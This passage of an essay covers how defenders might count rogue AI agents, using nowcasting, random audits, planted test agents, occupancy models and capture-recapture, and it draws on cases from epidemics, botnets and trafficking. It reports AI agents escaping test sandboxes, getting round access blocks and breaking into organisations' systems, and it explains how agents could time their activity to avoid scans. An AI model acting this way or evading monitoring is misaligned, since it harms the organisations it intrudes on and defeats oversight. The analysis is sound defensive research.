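| May | 100 | 100 |
| June | 90 | 100 |
| July | 70 | 100 |
| August | 40 | 100 |

An analyst who plotted the middle column would see activity fall by 60% in three months. The usual correction is nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete reports. In its simplest form,

estimated total = reports received so far / share that usually arrives by this age

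For August, 40 / 0.4 gives 100, the correct total. The estimate is less certain than a complete count would be, because a count of 40 typically varies by about six through chance alone, and dividing by 0.4 increases that to about 16.

Nowcasting also depends on the delay staying the same. If companies began reporting faster, so that 60 of August's 100 events arrived by the end of the month instead of 40, the same calculation would give 60 / 0.4 = 150, and defenders would see a 50% increase that hadn't happened. Delays changed during the pandemic. Eales and colleagues estimated that hospital admissions followed infections in the REACT-1 survey by 19 days in 2020 but by 7 days from September 2021 to March 2022.

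Careful surveys have delays too. When ONS published *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2022) on 15 July, the laboratory had not yet returned all the results for the latest dates, and ONS warned readers not to read too much into small changes at the end of the series.

For AI, delays can be much longer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say reports can take days, weeks or months to enter an incident database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, from May to July 2026. Editors add entries after incidents happen, so this isn't the number of incidents in those three months. To nowcast, an analyst would need the date of each event and the date it entered the database.

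### What three incidents looked like at the time

Several AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems in 2026, and outsiders did not learn of it for months. None of the three cases below involved a self-replicating population, but they give some idea of how long one might go unreported.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
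| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | 24 July | Organisations contacted on 27 July, public on 30 July |
| Google's Gemini carried out intrusions | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Unclear | Government told on 10 September |

In the Australian case, the agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly got round repeated access blocks, read files that weren't public and wrote other files to an internal server. Officials knew of no access to personal information. The government heard about the incident 84 days later.

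The apparent timing of the three cases depends on which date an analyst plots. A chart of publicly known cases by start date would have shown none for April, May or June if drawn on 1 July, but one in each month if drawn at the end of September. A chart by date of disclosure or confirmation would have shown one case in July and two in September, as though the problem had grown over the summer.

Anthropic found its cases because it suddenly searched much harder. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and had identified all three incidents a day later. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration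 had left them connected. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the breaches between April and July.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so these cases might otherwise never have been recorded in any database. One company's disclosure had made detection more likely at another. If this is common, discoveries will cluster after each well-publicised case, and apparent outbreaks in a chart of discoveries will be due more to publicity than to changes in the agent population.

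Anthropic published how many test runs it reviewed, which allows a comparison over time that the number of incidents alone would not. Of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six were involved in the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. If the company reviewed another 141,000 comparable runs next year by the same criteria and found 12 involved in incidents, that would be some evidence of a higher rate.

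### Keeping the search the same

The simplest remedy is fixed-effort monitoring, in which defenders repeat a search at regular intervals with the same tools, rules and number of hours. They can still use better methods elsewhere, but they leave those results out of the comparison. If the fixed search found 40 agents in spring and 30 in autumn, defenders could at least rule out a change in their own effort as the cause of the drop.

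Defenders will eventually have to change tools, and they can then run the old and new ones side by side for a while. In 2022, the UK's COVID-19 infection survey moved from home visits to remote collection of samples. The Office for National Statistics compared estimates from the two methods before combining their data, and found only minimal differences. If two tools disagree, analysts can use the overlap to convert the old figures to the new scale. For example, if the old tool finds 20 agents in a month when the new one finds 50, they can multiply the old figures by 2.5, provided the ratio holds in other months.

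Even if defenders search with the same effort each time, the probability of detection can change, because agents may learn to avoid the search. A rogue agent that worked out which addresses defenders scanned on the first of the month could stop its network activity that day, whereas people with COVID-19 did not change their behaviour to escape a random swab. To make the search harder to predict, defenders could keep the total effort fixed and choose the targets at random each time.

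Fixed monitoring is also hard to keep funding once a problem seems to be fading. REACT-1 ended after March 2022, just as free testing was about to stop and the official case count was losing much of its value. If defenders cut back a steady search because they were finding fewer agents, they could no longer check whether the decline was real.

### Random audits

A random audit can also estimate the share of agents that ordinary detection misses. In the earlier example of a model provider with 10 million accounts, reviewers sampled only flagged accounts, so they would learn nothing about the rogue accounts that the filter missed. To find those, they would have to sample from all accounts.

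Detecting a change takes a large sample when rogue accounts are rare. If 1,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to rogue agents, a random sample of 150,000, about the size of the ONS survey, would contain around 15. If the rogue accounts halved, the next sample would contain seven or eight, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. The provider would have to examine well over a million accounts to measure a fall of 20% with any confidence.

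Defenders might get more from a small audit by using it to calibrate a larger and cheaper count. *The local burden of disease during the first wave* did this for COVID-19 in England in 2020. A pilot of the ONS survey suggested that around 0.25% of the population would test positive in a fortnight in late April and May, falling to 0.03% by early July. By comparing those results with case counts from the same weeks, the researchers estimated the share of infections that testing found. They then applied that share to a longer series of case counts, after adjusting the early counts for the shortage of tests. A cloud company could inspect a random set of servers twice a year and use the results to correct its monthly count of alarms.

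An auditor also needs a list to sample from. ONS sampled private households and left out institutions such as care homes. A cloud company can sample its own servers, but nobody has a list of every computer on the internet, and the owners of most of them would not allow an inspection. Audits could give a reliable trend for rogue agents at the companies that take part, but would provide little information about those on hijacked home devices.

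### Planting test agents

Defenders could measure detection directly by planting test agents that behave like rogue ones, without warning the people who search for them. The share that the searchers find is an estimate of the detection probability, so

estimated units = real units found × test agents planted / test agents found

Here is a hypothetical case with 50 test agents in each of two months.

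| | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents found, out of 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Estimated detection probability | 20% | 40% |
| Real units found | 40 | 60 |
| Estimated units | 200 | 150 |

The searchers found 50% more rogue agents in November, but the estimated population fell by 25%. Fifty test agents are too few to confirm the decline. With ordinary margins of error for the detection probability, the population could have been about 120 to 360 in May and 110 to 220 in November. Defenders would need several hundred test agents, or many repeated trials, to be confident of a 25% fall.

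The test agents would also have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when nobody has confirmed a rogue population to copy. A constant error again does less harm than a changing one. If test agents were always twice as easy to find as real ones, both population estimates would be half the true figure, but the 25% fall would be correct. If the real agents learned to hide while the test agents stayed the same, defenders would overestimate their detection probability by more each month and see a decline even if the population were stable. Defenders would therefore have to keep updating the test agents to match the latest confirmed cases.

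Planting test agents also carries some danger. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests that the company believed it had sealed off from the internet. A test agent capable enough to imitate a self-spreading AI could cause the kind of incident that defenders were trying to count. Simple programs that only leave the traces would be safer. They could, for example, copy a very large file to a new server, start a model there and send requests at odd hours. This would test whether a sensor detects such traces, but not whether it can detect an agent that adapts when somebody starts to investigate. Whoever plants the test agents would also need a confidential register of them, so that somebody could subtract them from the final count.

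### Publishing effort logs

Defenders could keep a log of their search effort, listing the hours worked, the number of accounts or servers examined, and the dates on which they changed a tool, a rule or the definition of a case. An analyst can't measure the detection probability from this log, but can use it to see which changes in the count may come from changes in the search. For instance, England's official COVID-19 case count began to include reinfections on 31 January 2022, and anyone who knew that would not mistake the extra cases for faster spread.

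Keeping a log takes few resources compared with audits or test agents, and some organisations already publish parts of theirs. Anthropic reported the number of test runs it had reviewed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reported the number of posts at every stage and published the instructions for their scoring model, so other researchers could calculate the rates themselves and score later posts the same way.

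However, a detailed log would also help anyone trying to avoid detection, including an AI agent that can read the web. Defenders could promptly publish the hours, totals and dates of changes, but withhold the search rules until they had replaced them. That would let outside analysts know that detection had probably improved in, say, June, and treat a rise in sightings that month with caution, without revealing how to evade the new tool.

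## Which agents are seen and which are missed

Even when defenders keep their effort and tools the same, they are more likely to notice some agents than others. The detection probability in the earlier examples was an average over the whole population. An average of 5% a month could mean that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each agent. It could also mean that they have a 50% chance of noticing each agent in a tenth of the population and no chance of noticing the rest, so they could search for years without seeing 90% of the agents.

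### What makes an agent easy to find

Whether defenders can see an agent probably depends most on where it runs, and agents on home devices are the hardest to see from outside. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that a local agent's traces look just like those of a person on the same machine, because both use the same hardware, browser and network connection.

What an agent does also affects whether defenders see it. Decoys and intrusion reports overrepresent agents that attack systems, while perhaps only a suspicious customer would notice an agent that earns money from honest-looking online work.

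The size of the model can help or hinder detection. A small model can run on a cheap device, where model providers and cloud companies can't see it. But it also makes more mistakes that somebody may notice, such as repeatedly trying a failed command. If small models become more reliable, defenders will lose that clue.

Defenders will also find more agents in countries where providers share data and where searchers know the local language, so a map of sightings could easily reflect where people are looking more than where the agents are. For example, someone who searches the web for English phrases that agents tend to reuse will miss agents that write in Indonesian. Bollinger and colleagues deliberately left out which countries' laws require providers to disclose data, so their study doesn't show how large these gaps are.

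Some agents may also hide deliberately, but a small model doing work that attracts little attention, on a home device in a poorly monitored country, could be almost undetectable without trying to hide.

### Searching for more of the same

Defenders are better at finding agents that resemble ones they have already caught. Security tools rely heavily on signatures, descriptions of a known threat's traces that a program can match automatically. If defenders write signatures from the agents they have caught, the next agents they catch will tend to be similar.

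Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two kinds of agent, A and B, and defenders happen to find 12 of A and 8 of B in the first month. They divide the next 100 hours of searching in the same proportion, 60 hours for A and 40 for B. If they find agents in proportion to the hours they spend, they could keep recording a 60:40 split indefinitely, and each month would seem to confirm the one before. If they spent all their hours on the kind they had found more often, they would soon find only A.

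In a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect signatures to work less well than they do against botnets. The machines in a botnet all behave the same way, so one signature can identify all of them. Agents can vary their behaviour and write new code for each job, so the researchers expect signatures to be harder to write and to go out of date sooner. They also expect agents to blend in with legitimate AI tools and to spread an attack over several companies' models, so that no single company sees all of it. These are mostly predictions. If they are right, a count based on old signatures would fall as agents changed, even if the number of agents stayed the same.

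The main alternative to signatures is anomaly detection, which flags anything outside the normal range. Its record is poor, but an AI safety researcher told Bollinger and colleagues that it was the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before. Where defenders can carry out random audits, the audits are a better check on signatures because they don't depend on what an agent looks like.

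### How takedowns can hide a recovery

When some agents are easier to find than others, takedowns change the mix of agents that remain. Suppose a population starts with 900 conspicuous units and 100 quiet ones. Every week, defenders detect and remove half the conspicuous units, and no new ones replace them. They detect only 5% of the quiet units, whose number grows by 20% a week even after removals.

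| Week | Conspicuous units | Quiet units | All units | Detections | Average detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 455 | 45.5% |
| 1 | 450 | 120 | 570 | 231 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 225 | 144 | 369 | 120 | 32.4% |
| 3 | 113 | 173 | 285 | 65 | 22.7% |
| 4 | 56 | 207 | 264 | 38 | 14.6% |
| 5 | 28 | 249 | 277 | 27 | 9.6% |
| 6 | 14 | 299 | 313 | 22 | 7.0% |
| 7 | 7 | 358 | 365 | 21 | 5.9% |
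| 8 | 4 | 430 | 433 | 23 | 5.4% |

Detections fall every week until week 7, when they are 95% below their starting level. But the population is smallest in week 4, at about 264 units, and grows by nearly 40% to about 365 by week 7. Defenders who still assumed they were detecting 45.5% of all units would estimate from that week's 21 detections that only 47 were left.

In this example, no agent learned to hide and defenders searched equally hard every week. The average detection probability fell because defenders kept removing the agents that were easiest to find. Even if the number of quiet units had stayed at 100, the average would have fallen to about 8% in week 7. Growth in their number made the fall steeper and also produced the recovery.

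The depletion method, which estimates a population from falling catches, would also be wrong here. A line fitted to the first four weeks gives a starting population of about 935, close to the true 1,000, but it leaves only about 65 units at the start of week 4, when there are 264.

Defenders could spot the recovery by counting quiet agents separately from the others. Detections of quiet agents rise from 5 in week 0 to 18 in week 7, and their share of all detections rises from 1% to 84%. In practice, defenders would have to guess which traits make an agent quiet, such as running on a home device, and record those traits for every case. The early counts are also so small that chance could hide the growth for several weeks.

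### Agents that people control

Defenders can also make the opposite mistake and count agents that somebody controls. Fadilpašić's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (October 2026) reported on an agent that hijacked other people's AI models to mine cryptocurrency. The word "rogue" was misleading because criminals had built and configured the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* explains that researchers at the security company Symantec used a decoy AI service to capture the agent's full instructions. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included about 74 tools, some for stealing passwords and reinfecting machines. Defenders whose sensors recorded only the attacks could easily mistake many copies of this agent for a self-spreading population.

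Criminals and governments have delegated more and more of their hacking to agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a September 2025 campaign in which a group that Anthropic believed to be backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. In November 2026, Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* reported Google's finding that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents to find and exploit software flaws "without human involvement". They attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. People had set up the agents for this purpose, though nobody guided the individual steps.

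Control can also pass between a person and an agent during an attack. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an agent that started work after a person messaged it on Telegram. When its first attack failed, it researched other targets and chose one itself. When login checks blocked it, the person took over manually. An investigator who had seen only the middle of this attack might have concluded that nobody was in charge.

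Security tests like those behind the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins are another source of false positives. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* adds two more disclosures from the same summer. Meta admitted that its models had also reached other organisations' systems without consent, and the UK's AI Security Institute described agents that invented identities and tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Whether any of these agents "escaped" is debatable. If the testers could stop them, they don't count as a rogue population, but the organisations they reached couldn't have known that.

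These errors could make a shrinking rogue population appear to grow. Suppose that in one month defenders record 20 rogue agents and 30 criminal agents that they mistake for rogue ones. If the number of rogue agents halves to 10 while criminals double their use of agents, the recorded total rises from 50 to 70.

### Moltbook and the timing test

Observers made the same mistake about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Posts in which agents seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity got worldwide attention. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

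Li tried to separate agents that ran on their own from those that people were prompting. The software behind many of the agents woke them at regular intervals, usually every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each agent, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent.

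An accidental experiment gave the method some support. After a security breach, the site closed for about 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as you would expect if irregular agents had more attentive owners. However, Li had no known autonomous agents to test the method on, and 82% of all agents had posted too rarely to classify.

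An agent can run on a schedule and still be under human control. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that Moltbook's agents follow files written by their owners, which can specify their beliefs and the topics they discuss. So even the 15.3% had owners. A rogue agent that responded to events as they happened might post irregularly, and Li's method would then class it as human-influenced.

### Which behavioural signs experts trust

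Bollinger and colleagues asked three experts how to tell an autonomous AI from one that a person is directing. The experts were a cybersecurity practitioner, a researcher who models cyber threats and the AI safety researcher who favoured anomaly detection. All three doubted that timing was a reliable sign, because an advanced system could imitate human hours. The safety researcher added that an agent with no deadline might work at a human pace without meaning to deceive anyone.

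The experts found an agent's decisions somewhat more informative. They saw almost no difference between human and AI attackers in single steps, such as the response to a firewall, but thought that a whole attack might reveal more. Human criminals often buy stolen passwords or rent infrastructure from one another, whereas a rogue AI might do everything itself. It might also do things that no sensible criminal would. As an example, the safety researcher mentioned an AI that had tried to submit fabricated research to a public software project.

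All three experts trusted the agent's output most. The practitioner expected an AI to be too thorough, for example by disguising an entire program when a person would disguise only the part that mattered. Two of the experts were also suspicious when an attacker used the skills of a government agency against a trivial target.

These signs may be better evidence that an AI carried out an attack than that no human directed it. An agent that a criminal has allowed to take 100,000 actions could also be far too thorough, and it could attack trivial targets because each attempt costs its owner so little. The practitioner himself thought the line between human and AI attacks was blurred. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed only three people for this part of the study and had no confirmed rogue attack to test the signs on. More evidence may be slow to arrive because, according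 to the practitioner, security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI.

### What would show that nobody is in charge

An agent's behaviour alone is unlikely to show whether a person controls it, so investigators would need other evidence. A model provider or a seized server might hold a complete log of the agent's instructions. If the log began at the agent's launch and showed that no person had sent instructions for months, it would be much better evidence than a log of a single attack. In a ransomware attack that Sysdig disclosed in July 2026, no person gave the agent commands between the break-in and the ransom demand, according to Fidelis Security, but somebody may still have launched the agent and expected to collect the money.

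Investigators could also trace the proceeds. If stolen money or data ends up with a person, that person may be running the agent. If the agent spends all its income on computing power, it may be working for itself, although an owner could also be reinvesting the profits.

The best evidence that an agent is rogue might come from an operator who had lost control of it. If a company admitted launching an agent, showed that its stop commands no longer worked, and cut off the agent's access, and the agent kept running, there would be little doubt that it was rogue. An agent that nobody is watching is not necessarily rogue, because its owner may still be able to stop it.

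In most cases, defenders would probably remain unsure whether a person controls an agent. They could count agents separately as controlled by a person, not controlled by a person, or unknown. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that agents using critical infrastructure carry verifiable digital identifiers, which could shrink the unknown group by ruling out many legitimate agents. But criminals' agents would be as likely as rogue ones to lack a valid identifier.

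### What ecologists do about missed animals

Ecologists often fail to find animals that are present. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, introduced a way to correct for this by visiting each site several times. Their occupancy model estimates ψ, the share of sites where the species is present, and p, the chance of detecting it on one visit to such a site. If surveyors visit a site five times and find the species only on the second and fourth visits, the probability of that record is

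ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

If they never find it, either they missed it five times or it was not there, so the probability is

ψ × (1 − p)^5 + (1 − ψ)

The model finds the values of ψ and p that best fit the records from all the sites. MacKenzie and colleagues tried it on volunteers' records of frog and toad calls at 29 wetland sites in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites, but the model estimated that toads were present at about 49%, with a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points. Spring peepers, which are small frogs, were easier to detect. Volunteers heard them at 83% of the sites, and the estimate was 85%.

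For rogue agents, a site could be a hosting company or a single server. Defenders would inspect each site several times and estimate how many sites had at least one agent, not how many agents there were. If a hosting company has 50 agents and defenders remove 49, the company still counts as occupied, but it is much harder to identify as occupied. If each agent has a 5% chance of being noticed per inspection, the chance of noticing at least one falls from 92% to 5%.

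In simulations, MacKenzie and colleagues could estimate the share of occupied sites reasonably well with five visits if the chance of detection was at least 30% per visit. With two visits, the chance had to be at least 50%. When detection was rare, the estimate sometimes drifted towards 100%. Five inspections would miss 77% of occupied sites if the chance of detection was 5% per inspection, so the method would work poorly for quiet agents.

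The model also assumes that no site gains or loses the species between visits. Agents could break this assumption by moving or multiplying within days, and defenders would normally break it by shutting down any they found. A cloud company could limit these changes by inspecting the same servers several times in one day and delaying takedowns until it had finished. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2003) extended the method to species that spread to new sites and disappear from others. Defenders could use this version by repeating the day of inspections every month.

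False positives are a more serious problem, because the original model assumes there are none. Suppose 100 hosts have no rogue agents, but each inspection has a 2% chance of mistaking something else for one. After five rounds, defenders would have false sightings at about ten hosts. On average, the model's best fit to these data would be that all 100 hosts had agents, each with a 2% chance of detection per inspection. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011) extends the model to include false positives. Such corrections are much easier when some sightings are known to be genuine, but nobody has a confirmed sighting of a rogue population.

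The model also assumes that detections at different sites are independent. This assumption would fail if agents on twenty hosts shared a stolen key, because one alert about the key could expose all of them at once. The estimate would then look more precise than it was.

The estimate would also be too low if agents were easier to detect on some hosts than on others. Suppose 60 of 100 hosts have agents, and each inspection has a 50% chance of detecting them at 30 of those hosts and a 5% chance at the other 30. After five inspections of each host, defenders would have found agents at about 36 hosts and missed them at 24. A model with the same detection chance for every host would give an estimate of about 38, which accounts for only two of the missed hosts. Most repeat sightings come from the conspicuous hosts, which makes agents seem easier to find than they are.

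MacKenzie and colleagues' model can adjust for variation in the chance of detection when surveyors measure its cause, but they did not solve the problem for unknown causes. The model fitted data on spring peepers far better when the chance of detection could vary with air temperature. Defenders could adjust for the type of hosting company or the tool they used, but only if they recorded it at every inspection, including those that found nothing.

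## Estimating the unseen from overlapping lists

Occupancy models estimate how many hosts have at least one agent. Defenders could estimate the number of agents, including those nobody has found, with capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between incomplete lists.

Suppose a cloud company lists 200 units, a security firm lists 150, and 30 units are on both lists. The company has found 30 of the firm's 150 units, or 20%. If those 150 are typical of the whole population, the company has found about 20% of the population too, so its 200 units imply a total of 1,000. In general,

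estimated units = units on list A × units on list B / units on both lists

The two lists contain 320 different units, so about 680 are on neither. Biologists reason the same way when they tag some animals, release them and count how many animals in a second catch have tags. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in computer code.

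The overlap is the smallest of the three numbers, so chance affects it most. In this example, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 700 to 1,300. The method becomes less reliable as the population shrinks. If there were 100 units and both organisations found the same shares as before, their lists would have 20 and 15 units, with three on both. An overlap of two would give an estimate of 150, four would give 75, and zero would give no estimate.

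The formula also depends on four assumptions, and rogue agents could break all of them.

| Assumption | How agents could break it | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population: no units join or leave between the two searches | Agents copy themselves, and defenders shut them down | Too high |
| Correct matching: analysts can tell which units are on both lists | Agents move between servers and share keys | Too high or too low |
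| Independent lists: being on one list doesn't change a unit's chance of being on the other | One alert about a shared key exposes many agents to both organisations | Too low |
| Equal chances: every unit is equally likely to be found | Conspicuous agents get onto both lists and quiet ones onto neither | Too low |

### When two lists are linked

Suppose somebody tips off both the cloud company and the security firm about the same agents. If the lists stay the same length but the overlap rises from 30 to 60, the estimate halves to 500.

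The opposite error occurs when the two organisations watch different parts of the internet. Suppose 600 of 1,000 units run on rented servers and 400 on home devices. The cloud company finds 200 of the units on servers, a third of them, and can't see those on home devices. The firm mostly watches home networks and finds 120 units there, but only 30 on servers. About 10 units would then be on both lists, and the estimate would be 3,000, three times the true number.

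The cloud company's blind spot would not bias the estimate if the firm searched evenly. If the firm found 15% of the units on servers and 15% of those on home devices, it would still list 150 units. About 30 of them would also be on the company's list, and the estimate would be correct. So only one of the two lists has to cover the whole population evenly, as long as the lists are otherwise independent.

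Two independent lists can still give a low estimate if the same agents are easy for both organisations to find. Suppose each organisation finds half of 200 conspicuous agents and 5% of 800 quiet ones. Each would list 140 agents, 52 would be on both lists, and the estimate would be about 377 instead of the true 1,000. Agents that neither organisation can detect don't affect the lists, so the estimate leaves them out however many there are.

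As with occupancy models, a shared key could make the estimate look more precise than it is. If one alert about a key exposed all 30 units that appear on both lists, the overlap would amount to one discovery rather than 30.

### Searching a population that changes

Agents that start or stop between the two searches can raise the estimate even when the population stays the same size. Suppose the cloud company searches in May and the firm in June, and new copies replace half the units in between. Only about 15 of the firm's 150 units would be on the company's list, so the estimate would be 2,000, even though 1,000 units were running in both months.

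Takedowns cause a worse problem. Biologists put the animals back, but a cloud company would normally shut down the agents it found. If it shut down all 200 before the firm started searching, their lists would not overlap. The two organisations would have to search at about the same time and delay takedowns until both had finished, which could let the agents do more harm.

Computer scientists face the same limit with harmless networks. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (2011) describes a way to count the members of a peer-to-peer network by sampling them twice at random. The method works only if no members join or leave during the count.

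### Deciding whether two entries are the same agent

The cloud company knows an agent by its account and server, while the security firm may know it only by an address and the time of an attack. They can match their lists only if both recorded some of the same information.

Two entries should match only if they refer to the same running system. Identical weights and prompts don't establish this, because every copy of a model has the same weights, and the copies in Palisade's experiment also inherited their prompts. Keys and addresses are unreliable because agents can share keys, and addresses often change. An address combined with an exact time would be better evidence. If the firm recorded an attack from an address at 14:05, and the company's logs show which server had that address at 14:05, the two entries probably refer to the same agent, though several agents could be running on that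 server.

Small matching errors can change the estimate a lot. If analysts miss 10 of the 30 true matches, perhaps because those agents moved to new servers, the estimate rises to 1,500. If they find all 30 but wrongly match another 10 pairs that share keys, it falls to 750. The effect is large because 10 agents, only about 3% of all those listed, equal a third of the overlap.

*Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) tests capture-recapture on a population whose members may share an identifier. An attacker wants to count the visitors to a website on Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, but can see only the relays through which they enter the network. Several visitors may use the same relay. In simulations, the method worked reasonably well for small groups of visitors but was far off when the group made up just 1% of all Tor users. Similarly, defenders who matched rogue agents by their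 keys would estimate the number of keys, however many agents used each one.

Organisations that don't want to reveal their customers could compare coded identifiers. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity* (2017) describes surveys of hidden groups in which people identify each acquaintance by a code made from a telephone number and a few personal details. Researchers can then recognise the same person in two reports without learning who it is. For agents, the code would have to be made from an identifier that belonged to only one agent and was the same on both lists.

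### A count of Conficker-C that needed no matching

Botnet researchers have faced many of these problems. Rhiannon Weaver's *A Probabilistic Population Study of the Conficker-C Botnet* (2010) points out that internet populations often break the assumptions behind simple capture-recapture, because machines join and leave, some are easier to detect than others, and observers see addresses instead of machines. Weaver therefore estimated the botnet's size from the typical behaviour of one machine.

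Conficker infected computers running Windows. In March 2009, a new version, Conficker-C, began looking for other infected machines by sending requests to random addresses across most of the internet. Researchers had worked out how it chose the port numbers for these requests, so they could recognise them in summary records of network traffic. Weaver had records from a private network of about 5.4 million addresses, roughly 0.12% of the total, for the 51 days from 5 March to 24 April 2009. Since the requests went to random addresses, the network should have received a small but predictable share of them. The estimate was

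active machines = requests received in an hour / average requests expected from one machine

To calculate that average, Weaver used other researchers' analysis of the code and their tests of an infected computer. In the model, a machine sent about 130 requests a minute on each network connection when it started up and about 40 later, with an average of 1.67 connections per machine. At those rates, a machine that ran for a full hour would send about 4,000 requests, of which roughly five would reach the monitored network. Weaver also allowed for machines that were on for only part of the hour, and adjusted the mix of machines starting, running and shutting down to the time of day.

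The highest estimate was 1.06 million machines active in one hour. The number jumped on 17 March, when the botnet received an update, and then fell through April, because Conficker-C could spread only to machines that already had an earlier version. Counting addresses gave very different figures.

| What somebody counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses that sent Conficker-C requests to Weaver's network | 51 days | 33.6 million |
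| Blocks of 256 addresses containing at least one sender | 51 days | 1.09 million |
| Active machines, as Weaver estimated | Busiest hour | 1.06 million |
| Addresses that Kaspersky saw in the peer-to-peer network | 24 hours in April | 200,652 |

The first figure comes from Weaver's thesis proposal, *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (2010). It is 32 times the peak estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the first figure covers 51 days and the peak estimate covers a single hour. The Register's *Conficker botnet wake up call only pinged zombie minority* (2009) took the Kaspersky count as a sign that the botnet might be much smaller than people thought. In eWEEK's *Conficker infection analysis turns spotlight on number of compromises*, a Kaspersky researcher said the count covered only machines the company had detected in the peer-to-peer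 network and that millions were still infected.

Weaver also compared the number of machines with the number of addresses hour by hour. The number of machines per address was high before the March update and fell steadily afterwards. Weaver's explanation is that the infection first spread quickly inside large organisations, where many machines share an address, and that those organisations then cleaned up. If so, the number of addresses would have fallen more slowly than the number of machines. But the ratio would also have fallen if machines had started sending fewer requests than the model assumed.

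The internet research group CAIDA monitored Conficker-C separately and also saw a peak on 17 March followed by a decline. This supports the trend but not the estimated size. Before the peak, CAIDA counted up to 400,000 apparent senders an hour, which it attributed to other traffic that its software had mistaken for Conficker-C.

Weaver's margin of error, less than 10,000 machines either way, is much too narrow. It mostly reflects chance differences between machines, which largely cancel out across a million machines. An error in the assumed average would remain, so if machines really sent 20% fewer requests than the model assumed, the estimate would be 20% too low. Weaver was also unsure, by about a quarter either way, what share of the internet the network covered. The calculation drew a new value for each simulated machine, so these errors cancelled out too, but the real share was the same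 for every machine, and an error in it would have affected the whole estimate. Weaver acknowledged that small changes in the model's 67 assumed values could have a large effect. A later paper, *Visualizing and Modeling the Scanning Behavior of the Conficker Botnet* (Weaver, 2015), adds that laboratory tests leave out much of what people do with their computers.

AI agents would be harder to count this way because they can pick their targets and change how often they act, whereas Conficker-C machines all ran the same code and chose addresses at random. If defenders captured a few agents, they could measure the agents' average behaviour, but they would have to keep checking that the average still held.

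### Modern slavery in the UK

Statisticians have also used overlapping lists to count people whom others are trying to hide. In 2013, Britain's National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking. Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry), estimated how many there were in total in *Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014), and the government published the estimate as part of its modern slavery strategy.

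The names came from six kinds of source, which Silverman reduced to five lists by merging the police and National Crime Agency names. Applying the two-list formula to different pairs of these lists would give very different answers.

| Pair of lists | First list | Second list | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 94 | 567 | 18 | 2,961 |
| Police and charities | 1,169 | 567 | 68 | 9,747 |
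| Police and government bodies | 1,169 | 807 | 81 | 11,647 |
| Charities and the general public | 567 | 336 | 1 | 190,512 |

Silverman suggests reasons for the extremes. Local authorities refer people to charities (non-governmental organisations), which increases the overlap. Reports from the public often lack details, which may make them hard to match with other lists.

Multiple systems estimation extends capture-recapture to three or more lists and can correct for some of these links. With five lists, a person can appear on 31 different combinations of them, and analysts count the people on each. They then fit a model of the form

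ln(expected people on a combination) = constant + a term for each list in it + a term for each linked pair in it

The model's estimate for people on no list depends only on its constant. Silverman's constant was 9.056, the natural log of about 8,569 people. Adding the 2,744 known cases gave an estimated total of 11,313, with a 95% confidence interval of 9,918 to 13,046, which Silverman rounded to between 10,000 and 13,000. The model included six of the ten possible links between pairs of lists. For example, being known to a local authority multiplied a person's odds of being known to a charity by about 4.6.

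This estimate rests on little data. Of the 2,744 people, 2,523 were on only one list, so only the other 221 provided information about overlaps. Silverman warned that some people on several lists may have been counted separately, which would make the total slightly too high. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the links among people on the lists hold for people on none, which is hard to check.

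### Criticism and replies

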